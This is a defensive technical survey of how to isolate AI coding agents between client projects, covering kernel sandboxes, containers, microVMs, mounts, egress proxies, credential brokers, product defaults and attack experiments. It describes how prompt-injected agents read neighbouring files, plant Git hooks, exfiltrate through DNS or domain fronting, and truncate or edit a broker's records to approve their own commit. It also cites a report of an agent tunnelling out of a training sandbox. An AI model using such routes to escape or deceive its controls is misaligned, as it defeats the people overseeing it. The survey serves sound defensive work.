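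Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor, a separate process that makes decisions fixed rules can't express, such as which web host a command may contact. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks on it, and all came out as intended. In two of them, a command without permission for a private folder failed to read it, while a neighboring command with permission succeeded. These two checks closely resemble the case of clients A and B, but the developers were checking known cases, not trying to break in. They also assume that the kernel, the supervisor and the harness are trustworthy.

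### Containers

A container combines several of these mechanisms, usually namespaces and a seccomp filter. Client B's file doesn't exist inside client A's container unless someone mounts it there.

How well a container isolates depends on its settings. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a hardened example that removes all Linux administrator privileges, stops programs from gaining new ones, makes the system files read-only, runs the agent as an ordinary user and disconnects the network. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 system calls, and a custom filter can block more. Limits on memory and the number of processes protect other projects from a runaway program but don't affect which files the agent can read.

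All containers on a machine share its kernel. Podala Narasimha (2026) notes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that one kernel vulnerability is enough for code to escape its container. This is a particular concern with agents because their work includes running newly written code, and an attacker who controls an agent can have it run an exploit.

### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor puts another layer between the container and the host's kernel. It is a program that does much of a kernel's work but runs as an ordinary process. When client A's agent opens a file, gVisor receives the system call and looks for the file in the container's own file system. It handles most calls without involving the real kernel. An attacker has to exploit gVisor first, and from there has only limited access to the host's kernel.

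Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, set up three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, each with its own folders. One agent ran as root, the Linux administrator account, but this gave it no administrator powers over the host. All three exchanged messages through one chat server, so text planted with one agent could reach the others as an ordinary message. Perot and Chen built the system as a demonstration and advise against using its relaxed chat settings in real deployments.

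A microVM gives each project its own kernel. When the agent requests client B's file, this guest kernel searches a virtual disk where the file was never stored. An attacker who exploits the guest kernel gains access to the rest of client A's virtual machine, but needs another flaw to get out, either in the hypervisor or in the code that simulates disks and other devices. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, reduces the amount of such code by leaving out most simulated devices. Docker's microVM sandboxes let the agent act as administrator inside the virtual machine because Docker relies on the hypervisor for isolation, not on user accounts.

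Programs on the host that read data from the sandbox are also part of the boundary. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a system that starts a Firecracker microVM for each job. Ghosh tested the host code that reads network addresses, messages from the virtual machine and the agent's returned changes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input. This produced nine findings, all since fixed. Some of them may not have allowed an escape, but a small hypervisor gives little protection if the service next to it mishandles hostile input. Ghosh's first version also runs without Firecracker's "jailer", which would confine the virtual machine's process on the host.

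Specialists rank gVisor and virtual machines differently. Anthropic's guide rates both as excellent when set up correctly and says a virtual machine is not automatically safer, because much depends on its hypervisor and device code. NVIDIA's testers prefer full virtualization and describe gVisor's guarantees as potentially weaker. Both judgments are based on how the systems work rather than on measured attacks. For client B's file, the choice matters only if the attacker can exploit a kernel. If a hijacked agent has no such exploit, a namespace that omits the folder blocks the read as well as a virtual machine does.

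### Where to put the boundary

Developers can place most of these mechanisms around single commands, the whole agent or each project. The placement usually affects the safety of client B's files more than the choice of mechanism does.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox wraps each shell command. The harness runs outside it, as do the harness's file-reading and editing tools, its hooks and any local MCP servers (programs that offer the agent extra tools). The code editor Zed similarly sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tool. If such a sandbox leaves the disk readable, as Claude Code's does by default, the hijacked agent can print client B's passwords with a one-line command. The developer can have the kernel block commands from reading outside client A's folder, but the agent can still use the file-reading tool to open the same file, because that tool is restricted only by the harness's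 permission rules.

Boundaries around individual commands allow different steps of a task to have different limits. In Wang and Zheng's design, one command can read private data without network access and pass its output to another that has network access but can't open the data. A hijacked command can reach only what its step allows. It can still put harmful text or secrets into the output it passes on, so the developer has to decide carefully what each step receives.

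Running the whole agent inside the boundary puts file tools, hooks and local MCP servers under the same limits as shell commands. Anthropic offers a separate program that wraps all of Claude Code in the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap restrictions, and a container or virtual machine can do the same job. This protects the rest of the laptop, but if the developer mounts the parent folder so that one agent can work on all three projects, client B's passwords are inside the boundary and the kernel will let the agent read them.

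With a boundary around each project, the developer runs a separate harness for client A in an environment that contains only client A's folder. An attempt to read client B's files on the laptop then fails, whether it comes through the shell, the file tool, a hook or a malicious package. Of the three placements, only this one reliably stops client A's agent from reading those files. It also keeps the sessions' histories separate if each harness has its own storage. The developer has to maintain three environments and can add limits on single commands inside each one.

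### Mounts

Every useful boundary has openings, because an agent in a sealed environment could not deliver a bug fix. The first opening most developers make is a mount, a host folder that is visible inside the agent's environment.

With a direct mount, the agent and the developer work on the same files, so a change the agent makes in client A's folder appears on the laptop at once. Some files in a code folder run during ordinary work, including build scripts, editor tasks and Git hooks, which are commands that the version-control program Git runs at set moments. If a hijacked agent writes a hook, the kernel allows it. When the developer next commits from the laptop, the hook runs under the developer's account and can read client B's folder and the tax papers. Docker advises users to treat files from a directly mounted sandbox like a contribution from an untrusted stranger, and notes that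 the usual command for reviewing changes doesn't display Git hooks.

A direct mount can also expose more files than the developer expects. A hard link is a second name for the same file. According to Docker, if a file in client A's folder is a hard link to one outside it, the agent can read and change the outside file, because the access check uses only the path within the mount.

A read-only mount prevents these changes. It suits an agent that only reviews code, but an agent that fixes bugs needs somewhere to write. The agent can also still read any secrets in the mounted folder. Code folders often contain database passwords, cloud keys and tokens for package registries, so Anthropic recommends first removing the files that contain them, or copying only the source files the job needs.

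A private clone gives the agent its own copy of the repository to edit. In Docker's version, the virtual machine mounts the original read-only and makes a writable copy inside. The developer then fetches the agent's changes as if from someone else's repository, and the original doesn't change until the developer merges them. The agent can still read the whole original folder, including the secret files that Git ignores.

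Ghosh's system copies the project onto a virtual disk instead of mounting it, leaving out files that match a list of credential types, and later extracts the changes as a patch. A program on the host checks each changed file before writing it to the developer's folder. These methods let the developer inspect the work, but how much that helps depends on how well the developer inspects it.

An overlay file system can also hold back changes. It shows the agent a normal folder but stores its edits in a separate layer. According to Salaün, Landlock rules don't carry over between a layer and the combined view, so a rule that protects the original folder may not protect the version the agent uses.

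### Egress rules

The agent also needs a network connection to reach its model, download packages and contact GitHub. An egress rule limits the connection to certain destinations. The program that applies the rule has to run outside the sandbox, or a hijacked agent could turn the program off.

In a common design, the sandbox's only network connection is a local channel to a proxy, a program on the host machine that forwards traffic. The proxy allows requests only to host names on a list. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking everything by default and writing the rules with names, because the numeric addresses of outside services change.

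Checking names leaves some gaps. Anthropic's standard proxy relies on the name the sandboxed program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. A program can therefore name a permitted host on the outside of an encrypted connection and ask for a different one inside, a technique known as domain fronting. A program can also get stolen data out by encoding it in the names it looks up. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI about an agent that tunneled out of a training sandbox this way.

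Ghosh's virtual machines have no network card and can't look up domain names. The host looks up each name, refuses addresses on internal networks, and connects to the exact address it checked. It also requires the name at the start of an encrypted connection to match the requested host.

Even a perfect egress rule leaves the permitted destinations open, so what client A's agent can do on GitHub still depends on its credentials.

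### Credentials outside the sandbox

A proxy can keep the token out of the agent's sandbox, which holds a placeholder instead. When the agent sends a request with the placeholder, the proxy checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request. Client A's agent can use GitHub, but an attacker who copies every file and environment variable from the sandbox doesn't get the token.

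Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt a request before it can insert anything. To allow this, the developer has to install a certificate in the sandbox that makes programs there accept the proxy in place of the real website. Alternatively, a special tool, such as a Git service on the host, can take the agent's request and make the authenticated connection itself. This avoids the decryption, but the service has its own authority, so it has to check what the agent asks for.

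The proxy must also restrict where it inserts the real secret. If it replaced the placeholder anywhere in a request, an agent could put the placeholder in a public comment and have the proxy publish the secret. Ghosh's proxy inserts a secret only in requests to named hosts, and only in one header, a labeled field at the start of a request. It also removes the secret from responses, in case a server repeats it.

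Hiding a token from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. If the proxy adds the developer's broad token to every request to GitHub, client A's agent can read client B's repositories without having the token. Docker's sandboxes have a similar weakness with SSH keys, which many developers use to log in to other machines. The private keys stay on the host, but by default any process in the sandbox can use a helper program there to authenticate with them.

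The simplest remedy is a separate token for each client, which the proxy adds only to requests from that client's sandbox. NVIDIA's testers recommend brokers that issue short-lived tokens for the task at hand, so that a leaked one soon stops working. The proxy can also check the request itself. Sandlock can restrict the method and path of a web request, so a developer could permit only the addresses of client A's repository. Both approaches are logical access controls that depend on GitHub or the proxy interpreting each request correctly. The hard boundary supports them by preventing the agent from bypassing the proxy.

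### Disposable environments

A boundary that blocks access to client B's folder may still fail if the developer reuses the environment. Suppose the developer works for client A in a virtual machine on Monday, then removes client A's folder and mounts client B's on Tuesday. A program that an attacker planted on Monday is still there and can now read client B's files. Client B's agent may also find copies of client A's code in temporary folders. Podala Narasimha warns of such contamination when a sandbox is kept after a session ends, and recommends a new sandbox for each session.

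Deleting the environment also deletes whatever an attacker changed in it, such as the shell's start-up file or a common program, and the next session starts from a known image. In Ghosh's system, everything the agent writes outside the project's disk stays in memory and disappears with the virtual machine. Docker's sandboxes, however, keep their contents through a restart and lose them only when the user removes the sandbox. NVIDIA's testers suggest either creating a new environment for each task or replacing it on a regular schedule, such as rebuilding a virtual machine every week. With a weekly rebuild, a planted program has up to a week to act.

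Deleting a sandbox doesn't remove what has already left through an opening, such as a back door in merged code, an unrevoked stolen token, or a note in an outside memory store. The harness's settings are easy to overlook. When Claude Code runs inside Anthropic's separate sandbox program, it needs to write to its configuration folder, which is on the host. A hijacked session could add a hook there, which would run without restrictions the next time the developer started Claude Code normally. Anthropic therefore tells users to block writing to the parts of that folder from which Claude Code loads its configuration.

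A short lifetime also does not stop quick attacks, because an agent can read client A's secrets and send them to a permitted host within seconds.

### The mechanisms compared

The table assumes that each project has its own boundary with the whole agent inside, and that the shared components have no exploitable flaw.

| Mechanism | Main components that projects still share | Client A's agent blocked from reading client B's files? |
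|---|---|---|
| Separate user accounts | Kernel, programs with administrator rights, network | Yes, if folder permissions exclude other accounts |
| Seatbelt | Kernel, user account | Yes, if the profile denies the folder |
| Landlock | Kernel, user account | Yes, if the rules handle reading and don't allow the folder |
| Seccomp alone | Kernel, user account, file system | No, because it can't distinguish files by name |
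| Namespaces with bubblewrap | Kernel | Yes, if the view omits the folder |
| Container | Kernel, container service | Yes, if nobody mounts the folder or the service's socket |
| gVisor | Host kernel, which only gVisor can reach directly | Yes, if nobody mounts the folder |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor, device code, host services such as the proxy | Yes, if nobody mounts the folder |

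## What deployed agent systems put between projects

A product can include a good sandbox and still give client A's agent access to client B's folder, because someone has to turn the sandbox on and decide what goes inside it. Documentation and source code are the best evidence of what a product does when the user changes nothing. They show which limits the developers intended, but only tests can establish whether those limits hold against an attacker. Documentation and source code also go out of date quickly, and one of the OpenClaw defaults described here changed at least twice in 2026.

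### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant used through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. A program called the gateway holds the app connections and credentials and runs one or more agents. Each conversation with an agent is called a session. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, with either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another inside it. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools.

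Each session has a key that the gateway uses to route messages to the right conversation. The key doesn't authorize anything, and OpenClaw lists the belief that separate keys mean separate access rights as a common misreading.

Suppose the developer sets up one agent for client A and another for client B on the same gateway. By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read, search and message every other agent's sessions. Client A's agent can therefore read what the developer told client B's agent. Shell commands also run on the gateway's machine without approval prompts, so client A's agent can read client B's folder if the gateway's user account can.

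Operators can narrow the session tools. OpenClaw's *Configuration — cross-agent, session, and subagent tools* describes four levels:

- `self` covers only the current session.
- `tree` adds the sessions that the current one started. An agent's main session also gets all of that agent's other sessions.
- `agent` covers every session of the same agent, including those of other users.
- `all`, the default, covers every session on the gateway.

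GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) describes why these levels were added. Before February 2026, the session tools could expose one person's transcripts to another when people who didn't fully trust each other shared an agent. The advisory rated this as medium severity, with little practical risk for someone running a single agent. The fix added the four levels and set the default to `tree`. The default has since widened to `all`, and OpenClaw's maintainers now close reports about it as expected behavior. They reason that everyone on a gateway is within one trust boundary, so transcripts don't need to be hidden between users.

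An operator can also list which agents may contact each other, and both agents have to be on the list. But an empty list counts as no list, so every agent can contact every other. Deleting an agent also removes its name from the list, so deleting the last agent listed lifts the restriction for the whole gateway without warning. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse whatever nobody has allowed, an empty list would block all contact between agents.

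The levels restrict the session tools but not the shell. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, found that OpenClaw's July 2026 version kept transcripts as ordinary files in the user's home folder. An agent without a sandbox could presumably open them with a one-line shell command, even at the `self` level.

OpenClaw has a sandbox, but it is off by default. Once an operator turns it on, the default settings are strict, according to OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing*. Each agent gets its own container, with no network, read-only system files and no access to the agent's normal working folder. Most coding work would require loosening some of these settings. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the agent's tools run inside the sandbox, while the gateway stays on the host. Operators can also exempt commands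 through a setting called "elevated". The guide describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

By default, a sandboxed session can reach only the sessions it started, whatever the visibility level. This limit applies only to the sandboxed session, so if client B's agent runs in a sandbox and client A's doesn't, client A's agent can still read client B's transcripts.

A newer option lets an operator require a sandbox for everyone with a certain role. OpenClaw's *Modes, scope, and backend* explains that different guests of the same agent then get separate environments, and that a session can't opt out. But all of one guest's sessions with that agent share an environment, even if the operator asked for one container per session. If the guest works on two projects through that agent, both run in the same environment.

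OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that the defaults are open because the software is, out of the box, a personal assistant for one trusted operator. The maintainers also think most failures are simple cases of someone messaging the bot and the bot doing what they ask. They therefore advise operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act. They assume the model can be manipulated and want designs that limit the damage.

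This reasoning is mostly about people and doesn't work as well for projects. The developer trusts themselves, so OpenClaw's rule allows both clients' agents to share a gateway. But a stranger who writes a malicious issue doesn't need permission to message the agent, because the agent finds the text in client A's repository. If the attack works, the stranger gains access to everything the agent can reach, including client B's sessions. A developer who wants to keep the clients apart has to treat them like two people who distrust each other.

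For such people, OpenClaw advises separate gateways, preferably under separate user accounts or on separate machines. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes Fleet, an experimental tool that gives each customer a complete gateway in its own container, with separate credentials, stored data and messaging accounts. The containers can't contact each other directly, but by default they can connect to anything on the internet. OpenClaw recommends gVisor or microVMs for riskier work and separate machines for customers who are hostile to one another. The developer could use Fleet to give each client a gateway. This would keep the two clients' files, transcripts and credentials separate, as long as nobody copies the same GitHub token into both gateways.

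### NanoClaw

NanoClaw is a much smaller assistant than OpenClaw, and its author, Gavriel Cohen, presents it as a safer alternative. In *Don't trust AI agents*, Cohen (2026) argues that developers should treat every agent as potentially malicious. Checks inside the application, such as lists of safe commands and confirmation prompts, rely on the agent not trying to get around them, so Cohen wants something outside the agent to enforce the limits.

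Each NanoClaw agent runs in its own container, with its own files and session history. NanoClaw creates the container when the agent starts work and destroys it afterward. The agent runs without root privileges and can see only the folders mounted in its container. A separate list limits which folders a user may mount and by default blocks common locations for keys and passwords. The list is meant to catch the user's mistakes, and it is stored outside the project folder so that a hijacked agent can't edit it.

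Cohen's second argument against checking individual commands, in *NanoClaw V2* (2026), is that the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the context, as Siu and colleagues also point out. Cohen concludes that the agent should work freely inside its container, with controls at the points where something leaves it.

Much of the separation still depends on logical access control. In the April 2026 version, a proxy next to each container adds credentials to approved requests, and sensitive uses can require a person's consent. Cohen also recommends dividing agents by sensitivity. For example, a research agent might have internet access but no private data, while another agent has the data but no internet. A person approves each question to the research agent and then the reply, which NanoClaw shortens and strips of common injection patterns. The container prevents the agents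 from bypassing this exchange, but the person and the text filter control what passes through it.

In the running example, NanoClaw protects client B's folder if the developer creates one agent per client and mounts only that client's folder. Cohen's claim that an agent can't escape its container regardless of configuration is too strong, because a flaw in a shared kernel could let it out. A careless mount could also give the agent access to another client's files without an escape.

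Cohen's criticisms of OpenClaw come from a competitor, and OpenClaw's documentation supports only some of them:

| Cohen's claim (February 2026) | OpenClaw's current documentation |
|---|---|
| Agents run directly on the host by default, and the sandbox is optional | Correct |
| Without the sandbox, security depends on allowlists and confirmation prompts | Too generous to the default setup, which runs host commands without prompts |
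| With the sandbox on, all agents share one container | Wrong for the default, which is one container per agent; a shared container is an option |
| All agents can see all session histories | Correct for agents outside a sandbox; sandboxed sessions reach only those they started |

The defaults may have been different when Cohen wrote. Cohen also claims that most users never turn the sandbox on but gives no figures.

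Cohen also argues that a competent developer could read all of NanoClaw in an afternoon, since it has about 3,000 lines of code compared with OpenClaw's 400,000. This resembles Anderson's condition that a security mechanism must be small enough to analyze completely. However, the 3,000 lines exclude Anthropic's Agent SDK, the library NanoClaw relies on for much of its functionality, as well as the container software and the kernel that enforce the boundary. The small codebase makes it easier to check what NanoClaw mounts and which requests it approves, but a reader who finds no mistakes there still has to trust the kernel.

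### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products, a choice it explains partly by how well users can supervise the agent. Developers can usually judge a shell command but many office workers can't, so the company wanted the office product's boundary not to depend on the user's judgment.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and the user's own disk isn't connected to it. Code run in a chat about client A therefore can't reach client B's folder on the laptop or files from a session about client B. Anthropic designed the container mainly to protect its servers and to keep customers apart, and it separates one customer's projects only as a side effect. The container doesn't limit connectors, which link the chat to outside services. If the developer connects a GitHub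 account with access to both clients' repositories, a chat about client A can still reach client B's.

Claude Code, a coding agent, works directly on the user's machine. At launch it could read files freely but needed approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic later added a command sandbox that, by default, allows writing only in the project folder and blocks the network, but an agent working on client A's project can still read client B's folder. The network block makes it harder to send those files elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can copy client B's code into client A's folder, and the developer may later publish it.

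Anthropic also acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a careless approval can get the harness to run a command without the sandbox.

Anthropic's documentation describes how a Claude Code user can name another live session on the same machine and have Claude send it a message. This is useful when one session has to wait for another's work, but it also lets text from client A's project reach client B's agent. OpenClaw's session tools go further, since by default they also return other sessions' transcripts.

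Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, runs code in a local virtual machine. It mounts the folder the user selects and a `.claude` settings folder, and nothing else on the host's disk is visible inside the virtual machine. Code running there can read client B's files only if the user selects a folder that contains them. A settings folder that both projects use could still carry instructions from one to the other.

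Cowork users can make a mounted folder read-only, let the agent read and write, or let it do both but not delete files. Company administrators can restrict which folders employees may mount. Cowork has to resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, before it checks a path. Otherwise, a link inside client A's folder could lead to client B's.

In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop (the part of the harness that calls the model and runs its tools) was also inside the virtual machine, and no process outside could grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop to the host so that Claude could still answer and help with the repair. The company considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to the code that the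 agent runs. That seems right for the code, but the program that decides where each tool call runs is now on the host, so a flaw in it could matter more.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit there, and updates to the machine could break their dependencies. Some couldn't work inside it because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats local servers like any other software that a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow. This is probably the more important of the two moves for separating projects. A server on the host normally has the user's permissions, so one that offers file search could return client B's files to an agent whose own code can't open them.

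### Docker Sandboxes and OpenShell

Docker Sandboxes and NVIDIA's OpenShell provide environments for running other companies' agents. Both separate sandboxes from each other, and the developer decides which projects go in each sandbox.

Docker gives each sandbox its own microVM and network, and sandboxes can't contact each other directly. Docker also runs a separate copy of its container service inside each sandbox, so client A's agent can build and start containers without access to the host's service. The standard command for starting a sandbox mounts the current folder, so running it from the parent folder puts both clients' files in the same sandbox. Docker can also create a sandbox with no host folder mounted.

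Two features can reconnect the sandboxes. Local MCP servers that a user registers through Docker's gateway run on the host, as in Cowork. The other feature is a shared store of skills, which are instruction files for specific tasks. Docker mounts this store read-only by default for supported agents. If the developer gives client A's sandbox write access, a hijacked agent there can change a skill that client B's agent loads later, even if client B's access is read-only. The developer can leave out the store when creating a sandbox.

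OpenShell uses containers. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to isolate parallel AI agents* (2026) describes each sandbox as having a separate network, an unprivileged user, a system-call filter and Landlock file rules. Each credential belongs to one sandbox, and OpenShell removes it when the user deletes the sandbox. A folder is available in two sandboxes only if the rules for both allow it. OpenClaw can use OpenShell instead of its own Docker containers.

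This is close to a boundary around each project, but NVIDIA's description is promotional. NVIDIA claims that an attacker cannot get from one container to another through privilege escalation (gaining extra permissions). A flaw in a kernel that the containers share could make this possible.

### Eleven harnesses compared

Barbaste and colleagues looked for boundaries between projects in agent harnesses, most of which had published source code. They read July 2026 releases of ten systems, but for Claude Code they had only a March snapshot that had circulated publicly. They used Anthropic's Claude for much of the analysis and checked the findings against the code. They didn't run the systems to test the boundaries.

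| Source of isolation | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Built-in support for sandboxing on Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Optional use of a separate sandbox program from the same company | Claude Code |
| Containers or other execution environments that the user selects | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None, according to the study | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

The entry for OpenClaw describes its default setup but leaves out the optional sandbox, which Cohen had already mentioned in February. Other details may have changed since July. When Barbaste and colleagues updated their April edition after three months, they had to substantially revise three of its general observations. They now warn that claims about specific features can go out of date within weeks.

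OpenAI's Codex has the most extensive built-in sandbox in the study. On Linux, it lets an agent read the whole disk but write only in selected folders. Client A's agent therefore can't change client B's files but can read them, much as with Claude Code's default. Codex also blocks some dangerous writes within the project by keeping the folder that contains Git's hooks read-only, so a hijacked agent can't leave a command there for the developer to run later.

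Google's Gemini CLI lets users set which paths a command may read or write. It also removes environment variables that look like keys or passwords before running a command. In June 2026, Google ended the service for consumers and directed them to a closed-source successor, which outside researchers can't inspect in the same way.

The April edition suggested that large harnesses tend to include sandboxes, because the two largest in its sample did. Hermes and OpenCode, added to the sample in July, do not fit this pattern. Each has more than half a million lines of code but no operating-system isolation of its own.

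Hermes can run tools in a container or on another machine. If it runs them locally, it relies on rules, including twelve patterns that block catastrophic commands, such as erasing a disk, even when the user turns approvals off. These patterns don't cover reading another client's folder.

OpenCode has a logical control that follows project boundaries. It parses each shell command, works out which paths common file commands would touch, and asks the user before allowing access outside the project. It would ask about a direct attempt to copy client B's folder, but probably not about a script that builds the path while it runs. OpenCode's code also uses "sandbox" for Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. Worktrees stop two agents from overwriting each other's edits, but the same user account can access both copies.

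The developers of Pi, a minimal harness, deliberately left out a sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues report the developers' argument that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi asks whether the user trusts a project before loading most of the project's settings and extensions, but this doesn't restrict what the agent can open afterward.

Pi's security guide advises users to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine, and describes this as usually the strongest practical option. Running only the built-in tools there gives narrower protection, because the harness and its other extensions stay on the host. OpenClaw's sandbox and the current version of Cowork both use forms of this narrower arrangement.

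Pi's argument is reasonable, since a sandbox that covers shell commands but not the file-reading tool can easily mislead people. But users who don't follow its advice get no boundary, and client A's agent can read everything their account can. Claude Code's optional sandbox would at least stop shell commands from changing client B's files.

Stored memory can connect projects even when their files are separate. Barbaste and colleagues describe a background process in Codex that extracts notes from recent sessions and merges them into a folder in the user's home directory. Codex then adds relevant notes to new sessions. They mention no division by project, so a note that an attacker plants through client A's code might reach a session for client B. Gemini CLI puts the changes it extracts from past sessions in an inbox, where the user can review them and may catch such a note. Claude Code keeps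 a separate memory folder for each project, so it doesn't load client A's notes during work for client B, but an agent that can read the whole disk can still open client A's folder.

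## Attack experiments on local boundaries and access rules

Attack experiments test whether a boundary blocks what its documentation says it should. Researchers have seldom tried the same attacks on both hard boundaries and logical controls. Rashidi found almost no such comparisons among the 39 papers in that survey, so most of this literature doesn't show which kind of control would have protected client B's folder. Three studies from October and November 2026 come closer, but they cover files, programs and network connections on one machine, not databases or memory stores that several projects share.

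### An early experiment with isolated apps

By 2024, chatbots such as ChatGPT supported third-party apps, and one model read every app's description and data in a shared context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) tested a design that gives each app its own process, its own copy of the model and its own memory. A central program, the hub, carries messages between apps only if the user approves the exchange.

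Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to hijack another or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, an attack could succeed only if the user agreed to it. Permission prompts appeared in 7.6% of the attacks, and every prompt carried a warning. Wu and colleagues assumed that users would refuse whenever they saw a warning, so the 7.6% isn't a success rate. Isolation slowed about three-quarters of ordinary queries by less than 30%, and a sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much to run.

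One of the cases involved no attacker and was a small demonstration of accidental data mixing, which researchers rarely measure. A medical app collected details of the user's heart surgery to book an appointment. In the shared system, the model later passed those details to a flight-booking app that had made a vague request for personal information. With isolation, the transfer needed the user's permission.

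A year later, *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) described attacks on IsolateGPT that used only the text apps supply. A malicious app's output could interrupt a task or take over the part of the hub that managed it, and a misleading app description could change the hub's plan. IsolateGPT trusted those descriptions on the assumption that somebody had reviewed them. *ACE* proposed outlining the plan from the user's request alone, before the model reads any text from an app.

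The IsolateGPT results are now mostly of historical interest, since they come from GPT-4. The design also separates tools rather than projects. A single GitHub app would serve two clients' repositories, and running that app in its own process wouldn't keep the repositories apart.

### Seventy-four attacks on five setups

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, built a system called Zero-Trust Agent Cells and compared it with simpler defenses. The experiment closely resembles the case of clients A and B. It has two agents, each with its own project folder. Cell A belongs to the attacker and cell B is the victim. Cell A's folder contains a small Python project and a file of passwords, and cell B's contains a private file. A home folder outside both contains a login key and a shell start-up file. Every secret is a unique string, so Commey could trace where it went.

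Commey assumes that a prompt injection has already succeeded completely, and uses a script instead of a language model to make the requests that a hijacked agent might make. This tests the strength of the boundary separately from a model's susceptibility to prompt injection. Each attack has its own check for a real effect, such as a secret in a server's log or a changed file outside the project, and a defense's own report that it blocked an attack does not count as evidence.

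Commey ran the attacks against five setups:

- **No defense.** The agent can use every tool directly.
- **Tool allowlist.** The agent's tools accept only paths inside the project, certain Git operations and certain web hosts. Nobody approves individual requests.
- **Allowlist and command sandbox.** Programs that the agent starts also run under Seatbelt. They can read the whole disk, but they can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, and they have no network connection. The agent's own process is outside the sandbox.
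- **Broker alone.** A broker is a trusted program that carries out approved requests for the agent. This one checks each request, holds sensitive ones for a person and runs programs in a strict sandbox of their own.
- **Broker and cell.** The full system also puts the agent's process in a kernel sandbox, the cell, where its only route to files, programs and the network is through the broker. It can't even open its own project files without asking.

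All 74 attacks succeeded when there was no defense. The table shows how many succeeded against the other setups.

| Attack category | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker alone | Broker and cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Files left for outside tools | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
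| Forged or replayed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's process acting directly | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **12** | **2** |

The full system blocked 58 of the other 72 attacks and held the remaining 14 for a human reviewer, who took no action in the experiment. The held requests included an unreviewed commit, an upload to a sensitive address and attempts to read the password file. A careless reviewer could have approved some of them.

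The comparison somewhat overstates the full system's advantage. Eleven of the attacks forge requests or misuse approvals, and the simpler setups have neither signed requests nor an approval step, so they fail to stop these attacks almost by definition. Of the other 63 attacks, 45 still succeed against the allowlist and command sandbox, and 2 succeed against the full system.

### Reading the neighbor's files

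Three of the attacks tried to read cell B's project. The allowlist stopped the two that went through the agent's file and Git tools. In the third, the agent's own process opened the file without using a tool. This worked whether or not the command sandbox was on, because the sandbox encloses only the programs that the agent starts.

Using the command sandbox with the allowlist stopped ten more attacks than the allowlist alone, mainly ones that needed to write outside the project or open a network connection. But it didn't keep one project's files secret from another, because the sandbox doesn't restrict reading. In one attack, a Python script read the login key in the home folder, and the same script could presumably have opened cell B's private file.

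This matters because Claude Code's and Codex's default sandboxes also let commands read most of the disk. Commey imitated such products instead of running them, so the exact count may not carry over. But the gap comes from the read permission itself, so exploiting it doesn't require a cleverer attack.

### A broker the agent can bypass

Used alone, with the same rules as in the full system, the broker stopped or held every attack that went through it, except two leaks to a permitted web address. It stopped none of the ten attacks in which the agent's process bypassed it. That process read the login key and cell B's files, opened its own network connections, truncated the broker's log and edited the broker's records to approve its own pending commit.

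With the cell around the agent, none of the ten attacks succeeded. This illustrates Anderson's condition that a system must always invoke its reference monitor. Other logical controls depend on the same condition. Rashidi describes the Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. A strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%, assuming nobody compromises the checking software.

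Commey also removed parts of the full system to test which ones mattered. Removing the approval step let 18 more attacks succeed, the largest effect of any single part. Removing the rules that protect sensitive files from programs the broker starts let 7 more succeed. So isolating the agent isn't enough to protect what is inside the project, where the agent has legitimate access to most files.

Commey had to remove some parts in pairs to see that they had an effect. For example, one attack leaves a program running that swaps a folder for a link while the broker is reading from it. Two protections each block this attack. The broker refuses to follow links when it opens files, and the programs it starts can't leave other programs running. The attack failed in all ten trials when either protection was in place and succeeded in all ten when both were removed.

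### Names and objects

Many of these attacks exploit a single gap. A check approves a name, and the system then acts on a different object.

If a rule stops client A's agent from reading a password file, the agent may still reach it through a link with a harmless name in the project. A check that looks only at the name approves the request, and the kernel opens the password file. A hard link also works, as does typing the file's name in capital letters on a standard Mac, where the file system ignores case. Security specialists have known about this problem for decades, but agents make it worse because a hijacked agent can create the misleading names itself.

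Command allowlists can also permit more than intended. An allowlist may accept a program as read-only because it normally only displays information, even though one of its options writes to a file. Git can run other programs specified in a repository's settings, so an attacker who controls those settings can run their own code through a Git operation that was allowed as harmless.

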